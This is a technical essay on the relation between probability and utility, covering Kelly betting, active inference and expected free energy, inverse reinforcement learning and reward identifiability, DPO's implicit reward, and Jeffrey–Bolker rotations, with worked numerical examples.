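A belief of 0.5 is 0.368 nats from the truth, the same amount that Ortega and Braun's agent loses on its first toss. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) extends the loss term to continuous-time investment, where a portfolio's expected shortfall in log wealth is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to those that would make the portfolio optimal. Statisticians also test hypotheses by betting against them, and *A mathematical study of the excess growth rate* (2025) traces this application to the same connection. *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (2026) proves that the best long-run growth rate against a set of hypotheses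 is a limiting minimum KL divergence per observation.

The exact exchange assumes, among other things, that the gambler either cares about the logarithm of wealth or reinvests in an endless series of bets. Kelly assumes the second, and insists that the logarithm does not describe how much the gambler values money. It appears because capital multiplies from bet to bet, and a gambler who bets the best fraction of their capital will eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. If the series ends after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

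If the gambler can bet only one dollar a week and cannot reinvest the winnings, Kelly advises betting the whole dollar each time. The gambler then earns an average of 40 cents a week with a wire that is right 70% of the time, and 80 cents with one that is right 90% of the time. The profit doubles, while the information rises more than fourfold, from 0.119 to 0.531 bits. Qian's more general theory also requires compounding or an equivalent assumption. Qian derives a logarithmic measure of value from an axiom of scale invariance, but acknowledges that an additive axiom would produce a linear measure by the same argument.

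The bookmaker must also take no cut. If a winning bet returns 1.8 times the stake instead of twice, the gambler with the 90% wire should stake 77.5% of their capital, and growth falls to 0.285 nats, below the 0.368 nats of information the wire still carries.

Even when every assumption holds, the gambler's utility differs from negative surprisal because it also depends on the bookmaker's odds. The change in log wealth when s occurs is log b(s) − log r(s), which is the outcome's surprisal under the bookmaker's odds minus its surprisal under the gambler's shares. Suppose the gambler correctly gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the odds imply 0.8 and 0.2. The more probable outcome multiplies the capital by 0.75 and the less probable one doubles it, so the less probable outcome has the higher utility.

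## Active inference: goals as expected observations

Ortega and Braun infer an agent's utilities from how probable its behaviour is. Active inference also represents desires as log-probabilities, but it starts from the observations an agent expects to make. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues base the theory on the free-energy principle, according to which living systems persist by keeping the surprisal of their observations low. A fish on dry land receives observations that are very improbable for a fish. Getting back into the water makes its observations probable again and keeps it alive.

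### A preference distribution instead of a reward

Active inference encodes goals in a prior preference, a distribution p̃ that gives desired observations a high probability. A designer who already has a reward function can convert it:

p̃(o) = exp(r(o)/τ) / Σ exp(r/τ)

Suppose someone wants a thermometer to read "warm" rather than "cold", and the warm reading is worth 1.386 more. At τ = 1, the preferred probabilities of "warm" and "cold" are 0.8 and 0.2, so their surprisals are 0.223 and 1.609.

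Friston and colleagues see no need for a separate notion of value, because an agent that perceives and learns by Bayesian inference already works with surprisal. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. The agent then infers which actions would bring about the observations it expects, so perception, learning and action all use the same kind of calculation.

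The conversion also works in reverse, since r(o) equals τ log p̃(o) plus a constant. The preference p̃ therefore contains the same information as a reward function, and the designer still has to supply it. Using p̃ instead of a reward does put goals in the same unit as beliefs, nats, so an objective can add the two directly. The designer sets the trade-off between reward and information by choosing how sharply p̃ favours the desired observations.

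### Free energy in perception

An agent has a model p(o,s) of how hidden states s produce observations o. After an observation it uses variational inference to approximate the posterior p(s|o), choosing the q(s) that minimises the variational free energy:

F = E_q[log q(s) − log p(o,s)]

F = −log p(o) + KL(q(s)‖p(s|o))

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s)) − E_q[log p(o|s)]

The second line shows that F is never below the surprisal of the observation and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. The third line is the negative of the Gibbs identity's objective in the Bayesian case.

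Suppose the room is equally likely to be warm or cold and the thermometer is right 90% of the time. A reading of "warm" then has a surprisal of 0.693. If the agent keeps its 50–50 belief after this reading, F is 1.204. If it updates to the correct posterior, 90–10 in favour of warm, F falls to its minimum of 0.693.

### Expected free energy in planning

When the agent plans, it has not yet made the observations. It uses its model to predict the states and observations that would follow from a plan π, a fixed sequence of actions, and averages over them. The expected free energy (EFE) of the plan is

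EFE(π) = E_q[log q(s|π) − log p̃(o,s)]

where p̃(o,s) = p̃(o)·q(s|o,π) combines the preferred observations with the agent's honest beliefs about what each observation would reveal. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, a 2024 paper that they revised in 2026, prove that its two best-known forms agree:

1. Substituting for p̃(o,s) gives EFE = E[−log p̃(o)] − E[log(q(s|o,π)/q(s|π))]. The first term is the expected surprisal under the preference. The second average is the expected information gain, which is the mutual information between state and observation.
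2. By Bayes' rule, q(s|o,π)/q(s|π) = q(o|s)/q(o|π). The information gain is therefore the entropy of the predicted observations minus the average entropy of the observation once the state is known, which active inference calls ambiguity.
3. Preference surprisal minus the entropy of the predicted observations is KL(q(o|π)‖p̃(o)). So EFE is also this divergence plus the ambiguity.

In the thermometer example, the agent can either turn on a heater, which makes the room warm for certain, or leave it off, which makes warm and cold equally likely.

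| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warm reading | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Preference surprisal | 0.362 | 0.916 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.368 |
| KL from preferred readings | 0.037 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Expected free energy | 0.362 | 0.548 |

The agent prefers the heater, but by much less than preference surprisal alone would suggest, because with the heater on it already knows the temperature and learns nothing from the thermometer. If its preferred probability of a warm reading is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the expected free energy is 0.551 with the heater on and 0.345 with it off, so it leaves the heater off. In the second form, the agent makes the same choice because the 50–50 split of readings with the heater off is closer to the preferred 60–40 than the 90–10 split with it on.

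If the agent is also unsure about the parameters of its model, such as the thermometer's accuracy, a further term, called novelty, rewards it for learning them.

### Prior or likelihood

Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world accurate and adds a success variable whose likelihood depends on the reward. Active inference instead biases the model towards the observations the agent wants, without adding a variable. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the difference in exploration between the two approaches to this choice.

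The reason is again Bayes' rule, by which the log-likelihood of an observation, log q(o|s), equals log q(o) + log(q(s|o)/q(s)). The average of the last term is the information gain, so moving preferences from the prior over observations to the likelihood removes it from the objective. Millidge and colleagues confirm this with a hybrid that keeps the rest of active inference but puts the preferences in the likelihood. The hybrid's objective has no information gain term and matches that of control as inference in a fully observed environment.

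When they infer policies, control as inference and active inference both penalise divergence from a default distribution over actions. With a uniform default, this penalty produces random exploration, which is the only kind in control as inference. An active inference agent also explores deliberately, by favouring actions whose results it expects to be informative.

Control as inference and active inference also differ under partial observability, though less than Millidge and colleagues suggest. They say that active inference lacks the ambiguity term found in control as inference, but the second form of EFE contains it. For fixed plans and equivalent rewards at τ = 1, the two costs differ only by the entropy of the predicted observations, which active inference subtracts. An active-inference agent therefore gives up some reward for more varied observations.

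### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, ask when such an agent chooses Bellman-optimal actions, meaning those that maximise expected return from every state. They assume finitely many states and steps, an agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities, and exact inference about hidden states, and they let the temperature go to zero.

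As in the three-option example, reward outweighs entropy at low temperatures. In the heater example with the 0.6 preference, the agent uses the heater only when τ is below 0.44. As τ approaches zero, entropy and ambiguity only break ties between plans with equal expected reward. When the agent observes the state directly, it picks whichever of these plans leaves its future states most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

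Even then, the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. It considers every fixed sequence of actions, though such sequences cannot respond to what happens along the way. It weights each sequence by exp(−EFE), sums the weights of those that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to a sure reward of 0.6. The second leads with equal probability to a red or a blue room, where the agent earns 1 if it presses the button of the same colour. The standard scheme compares fixed plans, in which the button is chosen in advance. Such a plan earns only 0.5 on average behind the second door, so the scheme selects the first. An agent that takes the second door and chooses the button after seeing the room always earns 1.

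The recursive scheme, sophisticated inference, fixes this by planning backwards. It first finds the action with the lowest EFE for every state the agent might reach at the last step, then uses those EFE values to choose the action at the step before. Da Costa and colleagues prove that at zero temperature this is the same as backward induction and is Bellman-optimal over any finite number of steps. With partial observability, the result still requires exact inference, which the published version of sophisticated inference generally doesn't perform because it takes too much computation. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* also reports that policies did better than fixed plans in a maze with random transitions.

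These results show that classical planning is a limiting case of active inference. They do not justify the information term at ordinary temperatures, because the proof makes that term's influence negligible.

### Paying to see an irrelevant coin

A classical planner also values information, but only for what it can do with it. The value of an observation is

E[max E(r | a,o)] − max E(r | a)

where each maximum is over actions a. This is the expected reward of choosing after the observation minus that of choosing before it. It is never negative, and it is zero if the same action would be best whatever the agent saw. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup and the agent will earn 1 for guessing how it landed. Looking first raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so it should pay up to 0.5 to look. If nothing depends on the coin, it should pay nothing.

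Suppose an EFE agent faces the irrelevant coin and prefers every reading equally. It can lift the cup, watch a screen that shows heads or tails at random, or look at a blank wall. The possible readings are heads, tails and blank, so each has a preferred probability of 1/3.

| | Coin | Random screen | Blank wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference surprisal | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Information gain | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
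| KL from preferred readings | 0.405 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.405 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

The agent gains log 2 = 0.693 nats of information by looking at the coin. At τ = 1 it would sacrifice up to 0.693 units of reward to see the coin, although it will never use the information. If it samples its plan in proportion to exp(−EFE), it lifts the cup half the time and chooses each of the other two plans a quarter of the time.

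The screen is as random as the coin but gives the agent no information about a hidden state, so unpredictability alone does not explain why the agent prefers the coin. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how the designer describes the world. If the model includes a hidden variable that determines what the screen will show, the screen becomes as attractive as the coin.

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* defends the term by saying that expected free energy combines two established ideas. Bayesian decision theory chooses actions for their consequences, and optimal experimental design, which the statistician Dennis Lindley developed in the 1950s, chooses experiments for the information they provide. Scientists often cannot list the future decisions that a result will affect, so it makes sense for them to value the information itself. But they also choose which quantity to measure,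 whereas the EFE agent counts information about every hidden variable in its model equally. A designer who wants the agent to ignore the coin therefore has to leave the coin out of the model.

Da Costa and colleagues add that exploration usually earns more reward in the long run than acting greedily on imperfect knowledge, and that people explore too. This is a good argument for an information bonus when an agent cannot plan far enough ahead to work out how much reward its information will bring. The bonus is then a heuristic, like the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic, and it fails in the coin example. Someone who thinks that information is part of the goal would not call this a failure, but would need to explain why the agent's goal should include learning how the coin landed.

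### Does the term follow from the free-energy principle?

One possible reason to minimise expected free energy is that the free energy principle requires it. On this argument, agents minimise free energy, so when they plan they must minimise the free energy they expect in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reject this inference. They argue that the natural extension of variational free energy is a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future, and that it discourages exploration.

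The two quantities differ in one place. Variational free energy evaluates the beliefs an agent holds after an observation. Carrying this over to future observations gives

E_q[log q(s|o,π) − log p̃(o,s)]

whereas EFE has log q(s|π), the belief before the observation. The difference between them is exactly the information gain. If p̃(o,s) is the same as in EFE, the beliefs cancel and only preference surprisal remains, so the agent does not care whether it sees the coin. If the preferences are in the likelihood instead, the information gain appears as a cost, because it is the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after observing. The agent would then pay up to 0.693 to avoid seeing the coin. Neither version gives it a reason to look.

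Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement called the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence from the predicted future to the desired one, over states and observations together. This objective has a clear meaning and still rewards information gain. But with the same p̃(o,s) as before, it reduces to KL(q(o|π)‖p̃(o)), which is the second form of EFE without its ambiguity term. In the coin example, this makes the random screen as attractive as the coin, with a value of 0.405 for both.

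*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) describes the same cancellation. EFE lacks the structure of a variational free energy because it has no entropy term for the observations given the states. Adding that term produces a variational free energy but exactly cancels the ambiguity term. The paper instead obtains its planning method by minimising the Bethe free energy, an approximation used in message-passing algorithms, under additional constraints.

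*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* keeps variational free energy as the only objective and changes the model by adding "epistemic priors". One makes plans more probable if they lead to varied states, another makes states more probable if they produce predictable observations, and a third favours observations that are informative about the model's parameters. Minimising variational free energy in this enlarged model then minimises expected EFE plus a complexity term. The derivation is valid, but the priors depend on the beliefs the agent is inferring, and the paper chooses their form so that EFE appears. EFE planning can therefore be written as variational inference, but the preference for information still comes from an assumption added to the model.

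Champion and colleagues find a different gap. Besides the form with preferred observations, active inference has a version with preferred states:

KL(q(s|π)‖p̃(s)) + ambiguity

A published argument justifies this version by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred distribution over states. But when observations are noisy, one cannot derive the information-gain form from this version. The version with preferred observations yields the other forms, given a shared model of how states produce observations, but according to Champion and colleagues, no one has yet justified it rigorously.

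Converting preferred observations into preferences over states can also be impossible. If the thermometer is right only 60% of the time, no distribution over warm and cold rooms produces a warm reading 80% of the time. Solving the equations anyway gives the two states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. A designer who wants both versions to apply has to choose preferences over states and work out the preferred observations from them.

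Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice of version affects behaviour, but in the heater example it can. With the 90% thermometer, a preferred probability of 0.73 for a warm reading corresponds to 0.7875 for a warm room. The version with preferred observations gives 0.414 for turning the heater on and 0.444 for leaving it off, so the agent turns it on. The version with preferred states gives 0.564 and 0.526, so the agent leaves it off.

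In 2023, Friston and colleagues offered a new derivation of expected free energy, starting from the physics of systems that follow nearly deterministic paths. Champion and colleagues accept that it unifies the different forms of expected free energy when random fluctuations are vanishingly small. In that limit, each observation identifies the state, so preferences over states and observations are interchangeable and ambiguity is zero. Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents seek out situations where observations are clear, but the derivation does not establish that the term belongs there when observations are noisy, as with an unreliable thermometer. Both groups now agree that variational and expected free energy are different quantities, a distinction that earlier work had blurred.

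### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Designers of an active-inference agent have to choose its preference distribution. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four options using agents that had to get from the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did.

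Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, while soft ones spread it over the grid according to distance from the goal. Torresan and colleagues tested each kind with and without goal shaping, which gives the agent a different preferred tile at each step to mark out a route. They trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes of five steps. The agents evaluated 256 four-move plans, six of which lead to the goal.

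| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | all agents succeeded from episode 8 onwards |
| Soft, shaped | slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, unshaped | on the goal tile 15% of the time |
| Hard, unshaped | on the goal tile 14.2% of the time |

The percentages for the unshaped agents seem to measure the share of steps spent on the goal tile. An agent that solves the task is there for only one step in five, so 20% would be a perfect score. In most episodes at least 60% of these agents succeeded, but their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. The difference between 15% and 14.2% is too small to mean much with ten agents of each type.

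However, the shaped agents settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

The unshaped agents often gave some failing plans a higher probability than successful ones. They usually reached the goal anyway, because they summed the probabilities of all plans that began with the same action, and the successful plans together favoured moving right or down. Summing probabilities by first action can thus compensate for a poor ranking of plans.

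The experiment does not compare active inference with agents that maximise reward, so it cannot show which learns better. It does show that a designer who replaces reward with a preference distribution still has to make similar decisions. Making the distribution more sharply peaked is like lowering the temperature, and goal shaping serves the same purpose as giving a reinforcement learner extra rewards along the way.

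## Whether probabilities determine utilities

Active inference and Ortega and Braun's theory both convert utilities into probabilities with an exponential, and probabilities back into utilities with a logarithm. Neither utilities nor probabilities determine the other on their own, because the first conversion also needs a temperature, and the second needs a temperature, a reference policy and a value for every state.

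### The scale of utility

Doubling the utilities 0, 1 and 2 leaves an agent's preferences between lotteries unchanged, but at τ = 1 it changes the distribution from (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) to (0.016, 0.117, 0.867). One preference ordering over lotteries therefore corresponds to a family of distributions.

Ortega and Braun's conversion theorem lets a designer multiply a scale of desirability d by any positive number α before exponentiating and normalising it. Changing α can change how events rank, even though it only rescales d. With utilities 0, 1 and 2, the event "worst or middle option" has weight 1 + exp(α), while the best option has weight exp(2α). If α is below 0.481, the first weight is larger. Since more probable events must have higher rewards, getting one of the two inferior options then counts as better than getting the best one. If α is above 0.481, the ranking reverses, and the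 original utilities do not determine which ranking is right.

Unlike classical utilities, the distribution specifies how strongly the agent's choices respond to a difference in utility. An observer can measure this if the agent samples its choices from the distribution.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The conversion also requires the sum of exp(u/τ) over all outcomes to be finite. Suppose someone has to name a whole number and does not care which. A constant utility represents this indifference, but it gives every number the same weight, so the sum is infinite at any temperature. A different formula would not help, because no probability distribution can give every whole number the same probability. The probabilities would have to sum to one, but equal probabilities would sum to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise.

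Ortega and Braun state their theorem for every countable set of outcomes and every desirability function d that has an upper bound. Their proof divides by the sum of the weights without checking that it is finite. A constant d on an infinite set is a counterexample, because the sum is infinite. The theorem can fail even when d falls without limit. If outcome n has d = −log n, its weight is n to the power −α, and these weights have a finite sum only if α is greater than 1.

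A reference distribution p0 solves the problem whenever utility has an upper bound, because the average of exp(u/τ) under p0 is then finite. But p0 must give some numbers more probability than others, so equally good outcomes get different probabilities. Recovering the utilities from the probabilities therefore also requires knowing p0.

### The value of "A or B"

The probabilities of two events that cannot both happen add up. If utility is log-probability, the value of "A or B" is therefore

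u(A or B) = τ log( exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ) )

If A and B both have utility u, the union is worth u + τ log 2.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also assigned values to events in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), but with a different rule. As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, the value of "A or B" is the average of the values of A and B, weighted by how probable each event is given that one of them happens. If A and B are both worth u, so is "A or B". Bolker (1998), a mathematician who worked on the foundations of Jeffrey's theory, states the underlying condition on preferences: if A is better than B, "A or B" ranks between them.

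The log-probability rule violates this condition. In the three-option example at τ = 1, it assigns "worst or middle" a value of log(1 + e) = 1.313, which is more than the middle option's 1. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.731, using the probabilities 0.090 and 0.245.

The two rules disagree because under Jeffrey's rule an event's value depends on how good it would be to learn that it is true, while under the log-probability rule it depends on how probable the event is. Adding another way for an event to happen can only make it more probable, but a patient who hears that the illness is either a cold or pneumonia has not received better news than one who hears that it is a cold.

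The log-probability rule is sensible for valuing a menu of options. If an agent maximises expected utility plus τ times entropy, a free choice among the options is worth τ log Σ exp(u/τ) to it, and an extra option never lowers this value. So if A and B each have utility u, then u + τ log 2 can be the right value for someone who gets to choose between them, but not for someone who will get one of them without choosing.

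The surprisal of an event A under a reference distribution p0, minus its surprisal under p*, can satisfy Jeffrey's averaging condition, although a single surprisal violates it. If p* ∝ p0·exp(u/τ), then τ log(p*(A)/p0(A)) equals, up to a constant, τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(u/τ) within A under p0. This quantity ranks events exactly as Jeffrey's rule does for an agent with beliefs p0 and utility exp(u/τ), so the union of two equally good disjoint events is as good as each of them.

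### From choices to utilities

Now suppose an observer knows an agent's choice probabilities and assumes that it maximises utility minus a KL penalty. Taking logarithms in the Gibbs solution gives everything the choices can reveal:

log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) = (u(s,a) − V(s))/τ

The observer sees only π. The reference π0, the temperature τ and the term V(s), which is the same for every action in a state, all remain unknown. Each row of this table explains the choice probabilities (0.090, 0.245, 0.665):

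| Utilities | Reference policy | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | uniform | 1 |
| 5, 6, 7 | uniform | 1 |
| 0, 2, 4 | uniform | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | any |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 1 |

The agent in the fourth row has no preferences and acts from habit. The agent in the last row likes the third option least, but chooses it most often because its habits outweigh its preferences. An observer who doesn't know the reference can't infer even the order of the utilities from the choices.

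### Sequences of choices

When an agent makes a series of choices, the unknown term V(s) becomes a more serious problem. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. For a maximum-entropy agent, the soft Bellman equations give τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Hence

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

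Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function v can take the place of V, even if the observer knows the temperature, the discount and the transition probabilities:

1. Choose any v and use it in the formula to define a reward r.
2. If v gives the value of the next state, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s′)] = τ log π(a|s) + v(s).
3. The soft value of s is τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) = v(s) + τ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s), because the action probabilities sum to one.
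4. So v solves the soft Bellman equations. With γ < 1 they have only one solution, so v is the true value function for this reward, and π is the optimal policy.

With n states and k actions, we have nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The missing n numbers are the values v(s).

Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s), the negative surprisal of the agent's action scaled by τ. Every choice of v gives a reward consistent with the agent's behaviour, so setting v to zero is an assumption that every state is equally valuable to the agent.

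Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B and can press "stay" or "switch" in each. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it presses each button half the time. It may be indifferent, with every reward equal to zero. But the following rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.2 | 2 |
| Room B | 0 | −1.8 |

This agent gets extra reward for pressing "switch" in room A, but pressing it moves the agent to room B, whose value is 2 lower. After discounting, this difference exactly offsets the extra reward.

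If the "switch" button in room A breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent where it is, the two explanations make different predictions. The indifferent agent still presses each button half the time, while the other presses "switch" in room A with probability 0.858. Cao and colleagues relate this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that merely reproduces past behaviour cannot predict a new policy's effects.

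The prediction also depends on what the reward is for. If the agent earns 2 for arriving in room B rather than for pressing the button, pressing the broken button no longer earns the 2, and the agent is again indifferent. Past behaviour is consistent with both rewards, because pressing "switch" in room A had always led to room B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. It is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. Here, any of the rewards can be used to imitate the agent in the original rooms, but they give different predictions of what it will do after the button breaks.

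More data of the same kind would not show which of the rewards that fit the data is the agent's own. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to select one of these rewards, and bounds the error in estimating it from limited data. A small error means the estimate is close to the selected reward, which may still differ from the agent's own.

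Observing behaviour in a second environment does help. An agent with the same rewards but no concern for the future (γ = 0) would press "switch" 86% of the time in room A and 14% in room B. The rewards for the two buttons must therefore differ by 1.8 in each room, with "switch" having the higher reward in room A and the lower one in room B. Since the agent with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between the buttons, room A must be worth 2 more than room B to it, which determines all four rewards up to a shared constant. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities are enough in general, provided they differ sufficiently. A known deadline can also be enough, because the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

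They tested this on a simulated problem with ten states, five actions and random rewards. They fitted rewards to the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

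### Inferring what taxi drivers want

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Many distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy. Under this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is a weighted sum of the route's features.

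On new trips, the method's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually travelled, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. But maximising entropy only resolves the ambiguity about which distribution to use, so what drivers want remains ambiguous. Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of exact reward weights an ill-posed problem. They fix the scale of their rewards by setting τ = 1, and convert the resulting costs into seconds by assuming that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on interstate highways.

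The state-dependent term also appears here. Suppose drivers gained a bonus on entering each road and lost it on leaving. Along any route between the same two places, the bonuses cancel except those at the ends, so every route's reward changes by the same amount and its probability stays the same. Observing trips to other destinations would not reveal the bonuses either. Ziebart and colleagues largely exclude them by letting rewards depend only on the 22 features, so their weights depend on this assumption as well as on the drivers' behaviour.

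The sum over routes can also be infinite, because drivers can go round in circles. If there are two ways of making a loop, each with a reward of −0.5, there are 2ⁿ ways of making n loops, with a total weight of (2·exp(−0.5))ⁿ, or about 1.213ⁿ. This grows with n, so the sum is infinite even though every loop has a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues note this possibility and say that fitting the reward weights to trips that end rules it out.

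Their model fits less well when actions have random results. In that case they multiply the weight of a path by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Cao and colleagues argue that this implicitly treats the agent as short-sighted, as if it chose actions with probability proportional to exp(r) and ignored later rewards. They show that a related model, with a separate reward for each time step, can reproduce a far-sighted agent's behaviour perfectly while returning Q − V instead of the reward. Q − V equals τ log π, so the model has recovered only the surprisal of the agent's actions.

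### The implicit reward of a language model

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. In the standard method, a developer fits a reward model to these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise the predicted reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference model.

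Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skip the separate reward model by solving the Gibbs formula for the reward of answer y to prompt x:

r(x,y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore fit the language model π directly to people's choices. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this step as the method's key idea. The remaining term, τ log(π/π_ref), is the model's implicit reward.

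Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the trained model gives them 0.03 and 0.005. The two log-ratios differ by log 3 = 1.099. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the implicit rewards imply that people prefer the first answer 75% of the time at temperature τ = 1, but only 53% of the time at τ = 0.1. One cannot compute the implicit reward from the trained model alone, but the developer chose the reference model and the temperature and so knows both. The Bradley–Terry model also sets the unit of reward. This leaves fewer unknowns than in the taxi-driver case, though the unit is only as reliable as that model's assumption about how people choose.

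A term that depends only on the prompt remains unknown. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by such a term, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same predicted choices and the same optimal policy. DPO in effect picks the reward for which every prompt has a soft value of zero. This is harmless for training, but we cannot use the implicit reward to determine whether a good answer to a medical question is worth more than a good poem.

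### Trading probability against utility

So far the agent's beliefs have been fixed. Jeffrey's theory has a further ambiguity, because it infers beliefs and utilities from the same preferences between events. Demski (2018), in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, explains this with a picture he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow with horizontal coordinate P, its probability, and vertical coordinate Q = P·V, its probability times its value. If two events cannot both happen, the arrow for "one or the other happens" is the sum of their arrows, which reproduces Jeffrey's weighted average. The slope Q/P is the value V, so the agent prefers events whose arrows have greater slope.

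A Jeffrey–Bolker rotation turns all the arrows by the same angle. This changes the probabilities and values but keeps the slopes in the same order, as long as every arrow still points to the right so that no probability becomes negative.

In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or a right path and does not know which of two equally probable worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right one to a pleasant village. Rotating by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one gives:

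| Path and world | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.732 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.268 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.060 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.515 |

Before the rotation, the left path is worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.967 and 0.286, so the traveller still goes left. But the probability the traveller assigns to being in Right World, given that they go left, is now 0.75, although the choice of path was originally independent of the world.

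Rosas and colleagues give a formula for the same operation. They multiply each outcome's probability by α + βu, which must be positive, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and divide the utility by the same factor. They conclude that the original and transformed agents are indistinguishable. They also describe a complete swap, in which the rescaled utilities serve as probabilities and the probabilities serve as returns. This requires the utilities to be non-negative and have a finite, positive sum.

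Demski concludes that preferences determine probability and utility only jointly. In a later comment, he adds that an agent can have an expected value for every event without having a utility function from which to calculate those values. Some readers were not persuaded, including one who preferred to keep probability and utility separate by deriving probabilities from conditions on rational belief before bringing in utility. Demski accepts that other axioms, such as Leonard Savage's, exclude rotations, but he thinks they do so by "cheating".

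Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory excludes rotations because its lotteries come with stated probabilities. Before the rotation, a fair coin flip between outcomes worth 1 and −1 is as good as an outcome worth 0. The rotation raises the value of that outcome to 0.577. If the coin stays fair, the flip is now worth 1.732, so the agent prefers the flip. The original and rotated agents are therefore indistinguishable only if the observer has no independent way to determine the probabilities.

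Rotations also do not support the idea that more probable events must be more desirable. Before the rotation, the four outcomes are equally probable but have four different values. Afterwards, better outcomes are less probable. Rotating by 30 degrees in the opposite direction would make the golden city the most probable outcome and the bandits the least probable, without changing the traveller's preferences.

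## Whether entropy terms are compatible with expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to lotteries, and a soft or KL-regularised agent faces two kinds. The environment may respond randomly to an action, and the agent may choose its action randomly. The logarithm of an average exponential can appear in both cases. It is compatible with the axioms when the randomness comes from the environment, but conflicts with the independence axiom when the randomness comes from the agent's own choice, unless we reinterpret what the agent wants or knows.

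### Chance in the environment

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent likes exactly as much. For an agent with utility exp(βR), or −exp(βR) if β is negative, it is

C_β[R] = (1/β)·log E[exp(βR)]

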